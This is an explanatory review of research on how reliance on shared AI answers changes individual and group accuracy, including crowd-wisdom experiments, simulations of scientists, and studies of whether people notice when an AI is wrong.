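β is how much a person relies on the AI. If the AI's answer is 100 and people's average belief is 110, the AI moves to 109 when ρ is 0.1 (fast retraining) but only to 101 when ρ is 0.9 (slow retraining). Someone who hears 120 from her colleagues and gives the AI's original answer of 100 a quarter of the weight (β = 0.25) moves to 115.

In the long run, everyone arrives at the same belief. Acemoglu and colleagues judge that belief by how far it is from the simple average of the original evidence, which is the best estimate the community could have made.

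The paper mostly studies a community with a majority and a minority whose members listen mainly to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large, and people are five times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as in the other. The majority's evidence should then have 67% of the influence on the final belief, but without an AI it has 76%. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, shows the majority's influence after adding an AI whose training data represent both groups in proportion to their size.

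| Reliance on the AI | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in both groups | 70% | 68% |
| 5% in the majority, 95% in the minority | 80% | 72% |

The slow AI improves on 76% in both rows. The fast AI helps when the two groups rely on it equally but does harm when mainly the minority relies on it. In that case, the minority soon replaces its own beliefs with the AI's, and the AI then trains on those beliefs as though they were the minority's own evidence. A slow AI preserves more of what people thought before it influenced them. Training only on judgements people recorded before seeing the AI's answers should have a similar effect.

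Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If retraining is slower than a certain threshold, some range of training weights improves learning in every situation they consider, but no such range exists if retraining is faster. This is a demanding test, because the AI has to help whether people rely on it hardly at all or almost completely, and across a very wide range of segregation between the groups. With fast retraining, a developer who knew exactly who listened to whom and which people relied on the AI might still find weights that helped.

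Badly chosen training weights can do harm at any speed. If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes learning worse. When people rely only a little on the AI, favouring the minority helps at intermediate levels of segregation but does harm when the groups are very mixed or very separate.

The paper also compares one global AI with several local ones. In this comparison, there are two topics and two groups, and each group has evidence about only one topic. Each local AI trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local AIs improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI, and replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

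This is because the global AI uses the same training weights for both topics. Giving more weight to heart specialists would improve its answers about hearts but worsen its answers about kidneys. An AI that learned whom to trust on each topic would avoid the problem. The result is therefore a better argument against pooling everyone's opinions in the same way for every topic than against large general systems.

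All of these results depend on the AI learning from people. It has no evidence of its own, so it can't do better than a perfect average of people's evidence. If developers trained it on biopsy results instead of doctors' opinions, the training would add new evidence, and the theorems would no longer apply.

Baumann, Akçay and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, but they start from a different assumption, that an AI loses accuracy and variety when developers retrain it on its own output. The harm then depends on how badly the AI deteriorates and how strong an incentive people would have to do the work without AI.

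People may be able to prevent some of the damage. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which an AI tracks the average of a population. The simulation starts from Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population more successful in the long run, because copying works well only while enough other people learn for themselves. Adding the AI didn't change this. But the paradox disappeared when people could override the AI and relearn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. This works only if people find out that the answer failed.

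### When researchers all take the same advice

Agreement can also stop a community from discovering better answers. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 scientists, each looking for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do their research. The decisions interact, so a statistical method that works well with one kind of experiment may work badly with another.

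Interactions between choices make it easy to get stuck on an inferior approach. Suppose a scientist's current approach scores 6. Changing only her software would lower the score to 4, and changing only her experiment would lower it to 5, but changing both would raise it to 10. If she tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements, she will never find the better approach by herself.

In each round, a simulated scientist has a 10% chance of looking at the colleagues she is connected to and copying the most successful one, if that improves her score. Otherwise, she tries changing one decision within her expertise or asks an AI, which can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. She keeps a change only if it improves her score. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each set of conditions 1,000 times and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities without AI.

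They began with an AI that gives every scientist the same advice, which is to copy the current best performer's choices on ten of the twenty decisions. The advice improved the final results, especially at low to moderate use, if at least 80% of the links between decisions stayed within the ten that the AI advised on or within the other ten. If at most 70% did, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse.

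Uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by about 25% on average, measured by how many decisions two scientists made differently over the course of the search. Less variety wasn't always bad. When the two sets of decisions were nearly separate, scientists often agreed sooner because they had found something better. It did harm in two ways:

- Scientists copied an early success and stopped looking before anyone had found the best approach.
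- Scientists spent rounds asking for advice that didn't suit their other choices, when they could have been exploring.

The AI's early gains shrank but partly lasted when each scientist could explore only five decisions alone, and often turned into losses when each could explore 15. As with the hospital's reviewers, people who were better at finding things independently could lose more by relying on the AI.

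Randomising the advice, by recommending the choices of a random scientist from the top 10%, didn't solve the second problem. It helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely separate, but in that case it preserved the benefits even with heavy use. Personalised advice, where the AI considers all of a scientist's current choices and recommends the single change that would help her most, helped under a much wider range of conditions. With light use, scientists' approaches stayed as varied as they were without AI, or became slightly more varied. Personalised advice worked even better when scientists focused their own exploration on the decisions the AI couldn't advise on.

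But the personalised AI has an unfair advantage, because it has access to the true result of every change it evaluates, while the other two only copy what scientists have already found. To partly separate these differences, Fazelpour and colleagues tested an AI that copies a colleague's ten choices, as the uniform one does, but picks the colleague whose choices best suit the person asking. It did much better than the uniform AI, which suggests that fitting the advice to the person matters in itself, though this version also has access to the true results. Personalised advice, which other researchers have tested on human data, will be less reliable if the AI has to estimate those results from incomplete records.

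The harm from agreeing too early depends on the AI learning from people. The uniform AI can't recommend anything that no scientist has tried, and the more scientists follow it, the fewer new things they try. An AI that ran its own experiments could keep finding better options after everyone had agreed. But it could still give unsuitable advice if it ignored people's other choices, so the second problem would remain.

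Even in the harmful settings, the scientists see at once whether a change has helped, so bad advice wastes a round but never misleads them. The model therefore can't produce a mistake that everyone adopts and nobody notices, which is the main safety concern about convergence. Assuming such immediate feedback is optimistic, because in real research people often want an AI's help most on subjects where they can't judge the answer. Fazelpour and colleagues expect poor advice to do far more harm there.

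## Experiments on whether shared answers make individuals better and groups worse

In those models, equations set how much the scientists and doctors copied. Experiments can show how far real people move toward an answer they have seen, and how this affects their group's accuracy. The diversity prediction theorem implies that a group becomes less accurate only if diversity falls by more than the average individual error does, so a useful study has to measure both individuals and groups. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people saw one another's answers, with no AI involved.

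### When people see one another's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. For two questions they saw nothing of the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the other two they saw all 12 answers. The researchers paid them only for being close to the truth, so nobody earned more just by conforming.

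The guesses varied so much that an ordinary average was nearly useless. The true number of murders was 198, but the first guesses averaged 838 because a minority guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages ratios instead of differences. (The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.) The geometric mean of the first guesses for the murders was 174.

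When students could see other people's answers, their own became much more alike, but the collective error hardly changed and, if anything, fell slightly, especially in groups that saw the average. This was partly luck, because most guesses were too low and the ordinary average was too high, so seeing the average led students to raise their guesses toward the truth.

The paper describes this as a loss of diversity without a gain in accuracy, which is fair for the groups, but the individuals must have become more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the guesses, and the theorem holds for those too. So if diversity fell a lot and the collective error didn't rise, the average individual error must have fallen a lot. Despite the paper's title, the groups' combined estimates were no worse.

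The groups did become worse guides in another way. Lorenz and colleagues counted the answers above the truth and the answers below it, and used the smaller count as a score. The best possible score for 12 people is six, when the truth lies in the middle of their answers. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about one, and the drop was larger when students saw only the average than when they saw all 12 answers. Students also became more confident when they had this information than when they did not. Anyone who took the narrow range of answers, or the students' confidence, as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds that start with a shared bias, where social influence concentrates the answers around the wrong value.

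Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found a clearer benefit in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in food, and randomly assigned them to a control group, a centralised network or a decentralised network in which everyone had equal influence. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones. If the answers in the decentralised networks also became more alike, as they did in Zurich, the individuals gained even more than their groups.

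A group's average answer can become more accurate after its members see the group's answers, if the more accurate members are harder to persuade. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the average, the average doesn't change. But suppose the truth is 100 and three people answer 100, 110 and 150, which averages 120. The first doesn't move, the second moves a quarter of the way to 120 and the third moves three quarters of the way. Their answers are now 100, 112.5 and 127.5, and the average has improved to about 113. In a centralised network, everyone moves toward the person at the centre, whether or not her answer is accurate.

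*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of small-group discussion was enough to improve on independent individual judgements.

### Starting bias and the shape of the network

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Other work suggests that its effect depends on where the group starts. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment. It concludes that whether social influence is good or bad overall is an ill-defined question, because the answer depends on the group's initial accuracy and diversity.

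Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, using data from four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. They measured whether the first guesses on each question formed a symmetric bell curve or had a long tail of very high guesses, as in Zurich. Groups had smaller errors under decentralised influence when the curve was symmetric, and under centralised influence when it had a long tail.

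In their theory, outliers cause this. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 100, 100, 100 and 1,000, so the average is 325. A new estimate gives one randomly chosen person's guess a third of the weight and the group's average the rest. Three times out of four, the estimate improves to 250, and the other time it worsens to 550.

The mixture is usually closer to the truth, but it misses by so much more in the other cases that the expected squared error rises from 50,625 to 67,500. The theoretical case for centralisation therefore depends on counting how often the group gets closer, and Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure can change the result. A median would solve the problem in this example without giving anyone extra influence. In the real groups, centralised influence also went with smaller absolute errors, which extra weight on randomly chosen members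 would not produce on average. Perhaps the people with absurd guesses were also the most willing to change them.

Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that a group that regularly does the same kind of task could use its past data to decide how to organise itself. For instance, a hospital could do this for estimates of how long patients will stay, provided it had kept the doctors' first estimates.

### Forecasts of company earnings

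Estimize is a website where financial professionals, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) used the site's records to see which users had looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. The main sample contained 21,778 forecasts for 1,317 earnings announcements.

Individuals who looked were more accurate, by a little over 0.3 cents per share. This is a small gain, since even the average of all the forecasts typically missed by about seven cents. But the average became less accurate as more people looked. When Da and Huang split the forecasts for each announcement into two groups, the average of those made without looking was more accurate 62% of the time.

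Users chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In 2015, Da and Huang worked with Estimize to hide the existing forecasts from randomly chosen users. They paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the existing forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 announcements. If both methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the blind forecasts about 2% of the time.

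In a pilot with 13 companies, each person made a blind forecast and could then revise it after seeing the others. The average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate for ten companies, and the average of the revised forecasts was significantly more accurate for two. Estimize switched to blind first forecasts in November 2015. The published version, *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020), also concludes that independent forecasts produce a more accurate average. The experiments are good evidence that seeing other people's forecasts made the group's average less accurate, though we can't tell by how much from the number of companies affected. The evidence that seeing them helped individuals is weaker, because it comes from users who chose to look.

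One likely reason that seeing others' forecasts made the group's average less accurate here, but more accurate in Becker's decentralised networks, is that people on Estimize forecast one after another. Early forecasts influence later ones, which puts the early forecasters in effect at the centre of the network. In Da and Huang's model, each person mixes her own information with the average so far. Suppose three people have equally good and unrelated information, and the second and third each give half of the weight to the average they see. The first person's information then makes up 62.5% of the final average instead of a third, because it also influences the other two forecasts. Compared with blind forecasts, the average individual's expected squared error falls by 36%, but the final average's rises by 39%.

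Some users had more influence than others, for instance because they made more forecasts or had been more accurate. When their forecasts were on the page, people gave their own information even less weight, and looking at the page reduced the accuracy of the group's average more. But influential users helped the group when they brought in real information, and hurt it when they were too optimistic. When a company's share price was falling, the final average tended to be more accurate if they forecast earnings below the current average, and less accurate if they forecast above it.

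### When the shared answers come from an AI

An AI that everyone consults can be more influential than any user of Estimize. The most direct test of how this affects groups predates today's chatbots and combined a mathematical model, experiments and simulations. It focused on unique human knowledge, meaning what people know that the AI doesn't. With AI advice, people's choices became more alike and individually more accurate, but people lost some of their unique knowledge. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

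An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI classifies 80 out of 100 images correctly. A person working alone gets 70 right, including 14 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. With the AI's advice, she gets 78 of the AI's 80 right, but only six of the other 20. Her accuracy rises to 84%, but she avoids eight fewer of the AI's errors. The table shows what happens if several such people vote, assuming that their errors are otherwise unrelated.

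| Number of people voting | Majority right without advice | Majority right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 3 | 78% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 11 | 92% | 82% |
| 21 | 97% | 81% |

AI advice helps a group of three but hurts a group of 11. With advice, most people are wrong on the images the AI gets wrong, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to repeat the AI's mistake. A department where two or three doctors see each case has much less to lose from shared advice than a forecasting site with hundreds of users.

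The researchers addressed the problem by changing the advice, for example by personalising it. Using data from real people, they found that these changes worked well for both individuals and groups. This is more encouraging than the results for simulated scientists, whose personalised adviser had access to the true result of every change it recommended.

In the example, even randomly varying who gets advice would help. If each of the 11 people received advice on a random half of the images, individual accuracy would be 77% and the majority would be right 90% of the time, up from 82%. Giving each person advice on the images they find hardest should help more, but that requires first measuring what each person is good at.

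### Forecasting with a language model

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, looked for the same loss of group accuracy and didn't clearly find it. In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about the end of that year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Everyone had an AI assistant. One group used the newly released GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to forecast carefully. A second group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

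Individual errors were 24% lower with the careful assistant than in the control group and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. Much of this pattern came from a question about computing power on the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. When asked directly for the Bitcoin figure, the careful assistant gave about half the true value, and its users did slightly worse on that question than the control group.

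The researchers had predicted that the assistants would make the groups' combined forecasts less accurate by pulling people toward the same number, but their data did not consistently support this. With six questions, each group produced only six combined forecasts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The control group had a weak AI, so the experiment doesn't compare assisted people with people working alone.

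There are also reasons to expect less harm in this experiment than in the simulated groups. Participants had their own conversations with the assistant, and its answers could vary between conversations. Participants also didn't simply copy the assistant. The overconfident assistant's forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, yet its users had the smallest errors of the three groups on that question. Some may have used the assistant to find a sensible starting point and then ignored its conclusion.

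GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and it had no internet access in this experiment. Schoenegger and colleagues also cite an earlier tournament in which the original GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median forecast of a human crowd. People have more reason to accept answers from a current assistant that can look up recent figures. If thousands of people ask it the same question and it finds the same figures for all of them, their forecasts may be both more accurate and more alike than in 2023.

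### How good the AI is compared with the group

Whether that loss of diversity hurts the group depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the group's unaided average. The effect can differ between questions even for the same people, as the Zurich questions show. Suppose all the students had copied an AI whose answers were always 20% too low. The geometric mean of their own first guesses was 12% too low for murders and 19% too low for Zurich's population growth, so copying would have made the group less accurate on these two questions. On the other four, the guesses were 28% to 55% too low, so copying would have made the group more accurate.

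The students' guesses were too low on all six questions, so if the AI's answers had been 20% too high instead, moving a small part of the way toward them would have helped the group every time.

This also explains why a centralised network can be harmful when a person is at the centre and helpful when an AI is. An ordinary participant isn't especially likely to be accurate, and the group replaces its own average with her answer. An AI may be much more accurate than that average, but it isn't always, even if it is more accurate than every member.

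Consulting several AIs might give people less uniform advice. But *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from panels of AIs, notes that disagreement among advisers can reduce people's confidence and trust, and that people may conform to the majority.

### Learning an AI's errors

In the studies so far, people changed their answers after seeing someone else's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether an AI also changes the judgements people make without its help. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the displays were more sad. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own.

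The AI had learned from 50 earlier participants, who called 53% of the displays sad. It exaggerated their slight bias and called 65% sad. Glickman and Sharot found that this exaggeration grew when the training answers were less consistent, apparently because the bias is then one of the few patterns an AI can use to predict people's answers.

The new participants began to make the AI's mistake themselves. Before working with the AI, they called 49.9% of the displays sad. While working with it, they gave a first answer to each display before seeing the AI's, and 56.3% of these first answers were "sad" on average. By the last block of trials, the figure was 61.4%.

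Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no such shift. Other people's answers were less biased, but participants also deferred more to what they thought was an AI. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and in only 11% of disagreements with another person. When Glickman and Sharot labelled the AI's answers as a person's, the rate was 17%, and when they labelled people's answers as an AI's, it was 32%. The label therefore had a large effect on how often participants immediately changed their answer, and both the label and the answers contributed to the bias they learned.

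In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms: one that was always correct, one whose answers were about 25 points too high on average, and one with large random errors. They again gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

With the accurate algorithm, the average error of people's own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a follow-up with 50 people who worked longer and only with that algorithm, the error fell by about 3.6 points. People can therefore learn from an accurate AI rather than just copy it, and this kind of convergence improves their unaided judgement.

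With the biased algorithm, the average error was 14.7 points, not significantly different from the 15.0 at the start. But people's estimates were now 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 before. A manager who looked only at individual accuracy would miss this bias. In a longer follow-up with only the biased algorithm, it reached about five points.

A shared bias of 2.7 points hardly matters for one person whose typical error is much larger, but averaging can't remove it. The reported figures imply that people's scattered errors have a standard deviation of roughly 18 points. If those errors are unrelated to one another, increasing the bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points would raise the expected squared error of a ten-person average by about 20%. For a group of 100, whose scattered errors nearly cancel, the expected squared error would almost triple.

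The biased algorithm was less accurate than the people who learned from it, so the experiment doesn't directly test convergence on a more accurate AI. It is surprising that people picked up a systematic error from a source they should have ignored. Participants also underestimated the biased algorithm's effect on them, thinking the accurate one had influenced them more when the measured influence was the same. Neither algorithm resembled an AI that is nearly always right but has one rare blind spot. People might learn such an AI's strengths and its blind spot together, or they might encounter the blind spot too rarely to learn it.

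These results also show a limit of procedures like Estimize's. Glickman and Sharot's participants also committed to their own answers first, but they still absorbed the AI's bias from earlier cases. To keep an independent check, a hospital would probably need some reviewers who rarely see the AI's answers, but those reviewers would miss the training an accurate AI can provide.

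## Experiments on whether people notice when the AI is wrong

A reviewer who rarely sees the AI's answers is a useful check only if she gets some cases right that the AI gets wrong. If such cases are rare, convergence can't destroy much error detection. Several recent experiments give an idea of how common they are, because the researchers looked at the cases the AI got right separately from those it got wrong.

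### Separate judgements with a tie-breaker

The largest of these studies, by Berger and colleagues, draws on 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors judged skin lesions and growths in the colon, while laypeople judged online reviews, news headlines, videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. All ten datasets include decisions made with and without an AI's advice.

Berger and colleagues used the unaided decisions to simulate the tie-break procedure, in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second unaided person settles any disagreement. They took every possible pair of people who had judged the same case and calculated how often the final answer would have been right. Nobody tried the procedure with real staff, and a real tie-breaker might know that the case was disputed and judge it more carefully.

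The separate procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets. The average gain was 4.45 percentage points, ranging from almost nothing for beer reviews to nearly seven points for spotting fake hotel reviews. It needed the second person in between a fifth and a half of cases. But the average combines a large gain on the cases the AI got right with a large loss on the cases it got wrong:

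| Difference in accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI advice, compared with unaided people | +5.5 | −5.3 |
| Separate procedure, compared with unaided people | +15.9 | −17.2 |
| Separate procedure, compared with people with AI advice | +10.4 | −11.9 |

The first row, which follows from the other two, shows the effect of seeing the AI's answer. Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy about as much as correct advice raised it. The advice helped overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. In 1,000 cases, that means about 42 extra correct answers and about 12 extra mistakes.

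When there are only two possible answers, the separate procedure gives the same result as a majority vote between the AI and two people. Both people must be right to overturn a wrong AI answer, which explains the second row even though the AI influenced nobody in that procedure. Suppose 60% of people would get a case right. If the AI is wrong, the procedure is right only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If the AI is right, the procedure fails only when both people are wrong, so it is right 84% of the time. One unaided person would be right 60% of the time, so the procedure does 24 percentage points worse when the AI is wrong and 24 points better when the AI is right.

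In any such case, the gain from a correct AI vote equals the loss from an incorrect one, whatever share of people would get the case right. Giving the AI a vote therefore helps overall whenever the AI is right more often than it is wrong, as long as people find the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong equally hard. It also makes the AI's mistakes harder to overturn, even if everyone's judgement stays fully independent.

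### Keeping an answer and noticing an error

People who saw the AI's advice rejected its wrong answers 80% of the time when they had initially disagreed with them, while tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers in 47% of disputed cases. These results do not necessarily show that people notice errors better when they can see the AI's answer.

However, the advised people in the 80% figure had already given the right answer and only had to keep it. They were almost as stubborn when they were wrong. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A tie-breaker, who has no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, because cases that misled the AI also misled her.

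Berger and colleagues measure how well people tell good advice from bad separately from how readily they accept advice in general. They use d′, a measure from signal detection theory that converts the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice into positions on a bell curve and takes the difference. A d′ of zero means that people accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. Accepting 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice gives a d′ of about 0.43. Someone with that d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice would judge it correctly less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

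The advised people resisted most wrong answers but weren't good at recognising them, and their resistance also lowered their accuracy. Across all the disputes, they ended up with the right answer in roughly 52% of cases. The tie-breakers were right in roughly 62%, about the same as an institution that always sided with the AI. On these averages, adding an ordinary second person makes the decision no more accurate than always siding with the AI, though adding a better one does. In the five studies that measured the same people with and without advice, pairing someone with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points compared with AI advice, while a tie-breaker from the least accurate third lowered it by 1 to 3.

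Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve people's overall ability to tell right answers from wrong ones either, according to Berger and colleagues, who looked at 16 versions of AI advice with explanations from four of the datasets. The separate procedure was still more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so were poor tie-breakers.

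Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. In four datasets, different people made the decisions with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often people changed their minds. They also counted undecided AI answers as wrong. In the headline dataset, at least 13 of the AI's 19 "errors" were undecided answers, and a person who ignores an undecided answer hasn't detected a mistake.

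The separate procedure records what the first person thought before anyone mentioned the AI, which is a safety advantage that its accuracy doesn't reflect. Even if the tie-breaker wrongly sides with the AI, an institution can review such disputes later and look for a pattern. The AIs in these data were wrong in nearly four out of ten disputes, so reviewing disputes would uncover many errors. The rate was that high only because these AIs were much less accurate than the 98% assumed in the hospital example.

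### How often people are right where the AI is wrong

People can catch only the errors they wouldn't make themselves. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured this with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small language model OpenAI released in 2025. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to detecting deception. The AI answered 69% of the test questions correctly. Three to five people also answered each question, and their majority answer was correct on 50%.

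People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method for deciding whom to trust would have raised accuracy from about 69% to 78%. People were right on less than a third of the questions the AI got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right on nearly half of those questions.

Xu and colleagues tried methods that passed a question to people when the AI's confidence was low. These raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to tell such a gain from chance. The main obstacle was that the AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, it was no better than a coin toss at telling them apart.

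The researchers then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions of this kind, people's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. People gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the figures don't fully support that. People who saw the suggestions did no better on the AI's errors than people who saw nothing, but there is no sign that they did worse. Participants' comments and answers do support part of the interpretation. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second even when the second was right, and on tedious questions some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

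In another form of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This helped with questions about long texts, but not at all with detecting deception. For one conversation that included gardening advice, the AI produced questions about the gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people never got the chance to judge that.

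People also had the most to add on deception. In the Hidden Agenda test, people were right on 50 of 60 questions and the AI on 49, but they made different mistakes. People were better at spotting social manipulation, and the AI was better at spotting technical threats. In another test, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations. The participants were laypeople. Specialists might catch many more of the AI's errors on the science questions, but they might also have been trained to look for more of the same things as the AI.

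### Showing evidence without a verdict

If seeing an AI's verdict pulls people toward its mistakes, showing them only the evidence might help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this by asking people to check facts. They took 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and built an AI that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common rating, and took the share of runs that agreed with that rating as the AI's confidence.

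The AI was right 87.7% of the time and a typical unaided rater 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, however, the AI fell to 60.5%, while the majority of raters was right on 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (This is slightly flattering, since the researchers chose the cut-off by looking at the same sentences.)

They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Only showing the search results and quotations alone improved accuracy overall. When the AI's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. The evidence did not lower accuracy when the verdict was wrong, as raters who saw it were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those without help.

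Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, while a verdict alone had no clear effect in those cases. Showing raters two arguments, one for each possible verdict, removed both the harm when the AI was wrong and the benefit when it was right.

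This is the best evidence here that people can use an AI's work without losing their ability to catch its mistakes. The likely reason is that the AI often finds good evidence even when its verdict is wrong. If it finds the right web page but misreads it, a person who sees only the page can still read it correctly. Showing people the evidence would help much less if the AI had missed the page that mattered.

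The benefit may not last. When the same pool of raters returned with more practice, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, possibly in part because some weaker raters had dropped out. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full package of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters with no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help changes as people improve. If an institution tests its AI assistance only once, with new staff, that assistance could be making them less accurate a year later.

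The AI made about 236 errors in the whole set, but only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were in sentences where the AI was more confident. Nobody would have checked those sentences under this arrangement, so better assistance would not have helped people catch these errors.

### Several AI advisers

People might notice errors more easily if they could compare several AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* reports experiments with 348 people who made 50 predictions each, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They answered first, then saw the advice of one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Each AI was right in 70% of cases, but the AIs could disagree on any given case.

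People were slightly more accurate with three AIs than with one, by about three points on the income task and four on the speed-dating task, but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five AIs were no better than one. The table shows how people reacted when the majority of a three-AI panel contradicted them.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong panel: unanimous | Same, with one AI dissenting | Switched to a right panel's answer: unanimous | Same, with one AI dissenting |
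|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI on a panel made people far more likely to keep a right answer, but also much less likely to correct a wrong one. They were responding to how much the panel agreed, and could barely tell whether it was right. People became more confident in their final answers when the panel was unanimous and less confident when one AI dissented.

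Giving unanimous advice more weight is sensible if the AIs' errors are unrelated. If three such AIs were each right 70% of the time, they would be right 93% of the time when unanimous, and a two-to-one majority would be right 70% of the time. But three copies of the same AI would always be unanimous and still right only 70% of the time. The AIs in the experiment were somewhere in between, since they were simple models that had learned from the same 500 cases. Users can't tell from a panel's answers to one case how independent its members are, so unanimous advice from similar AIs can remove people's resistance without being any more reliable.

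The effect of unanimity may be smaller than the table suggests, because the experimenters didn't decide at random when the AIs would agree. Cases that fooled all three AIs were probably more misleading than cases that fooled two, which may be why people doubted their right answers on them. It would be worth repeating the experiment with the same cases and randomly assigned dissent. If the effect held up, an institution could include an AI with different training, though it should expect people to reject more good advice as well.

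### When people stop saying "I don't know"

When people admit that they don't know something, anyone supervising them can see which cases need a better-informed judge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when they have advice from an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and a language model that almost always got them wrong.

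In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when people were not paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without it, so many must have abandoned an answer they would have got right. The average confidence of people with access was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without.

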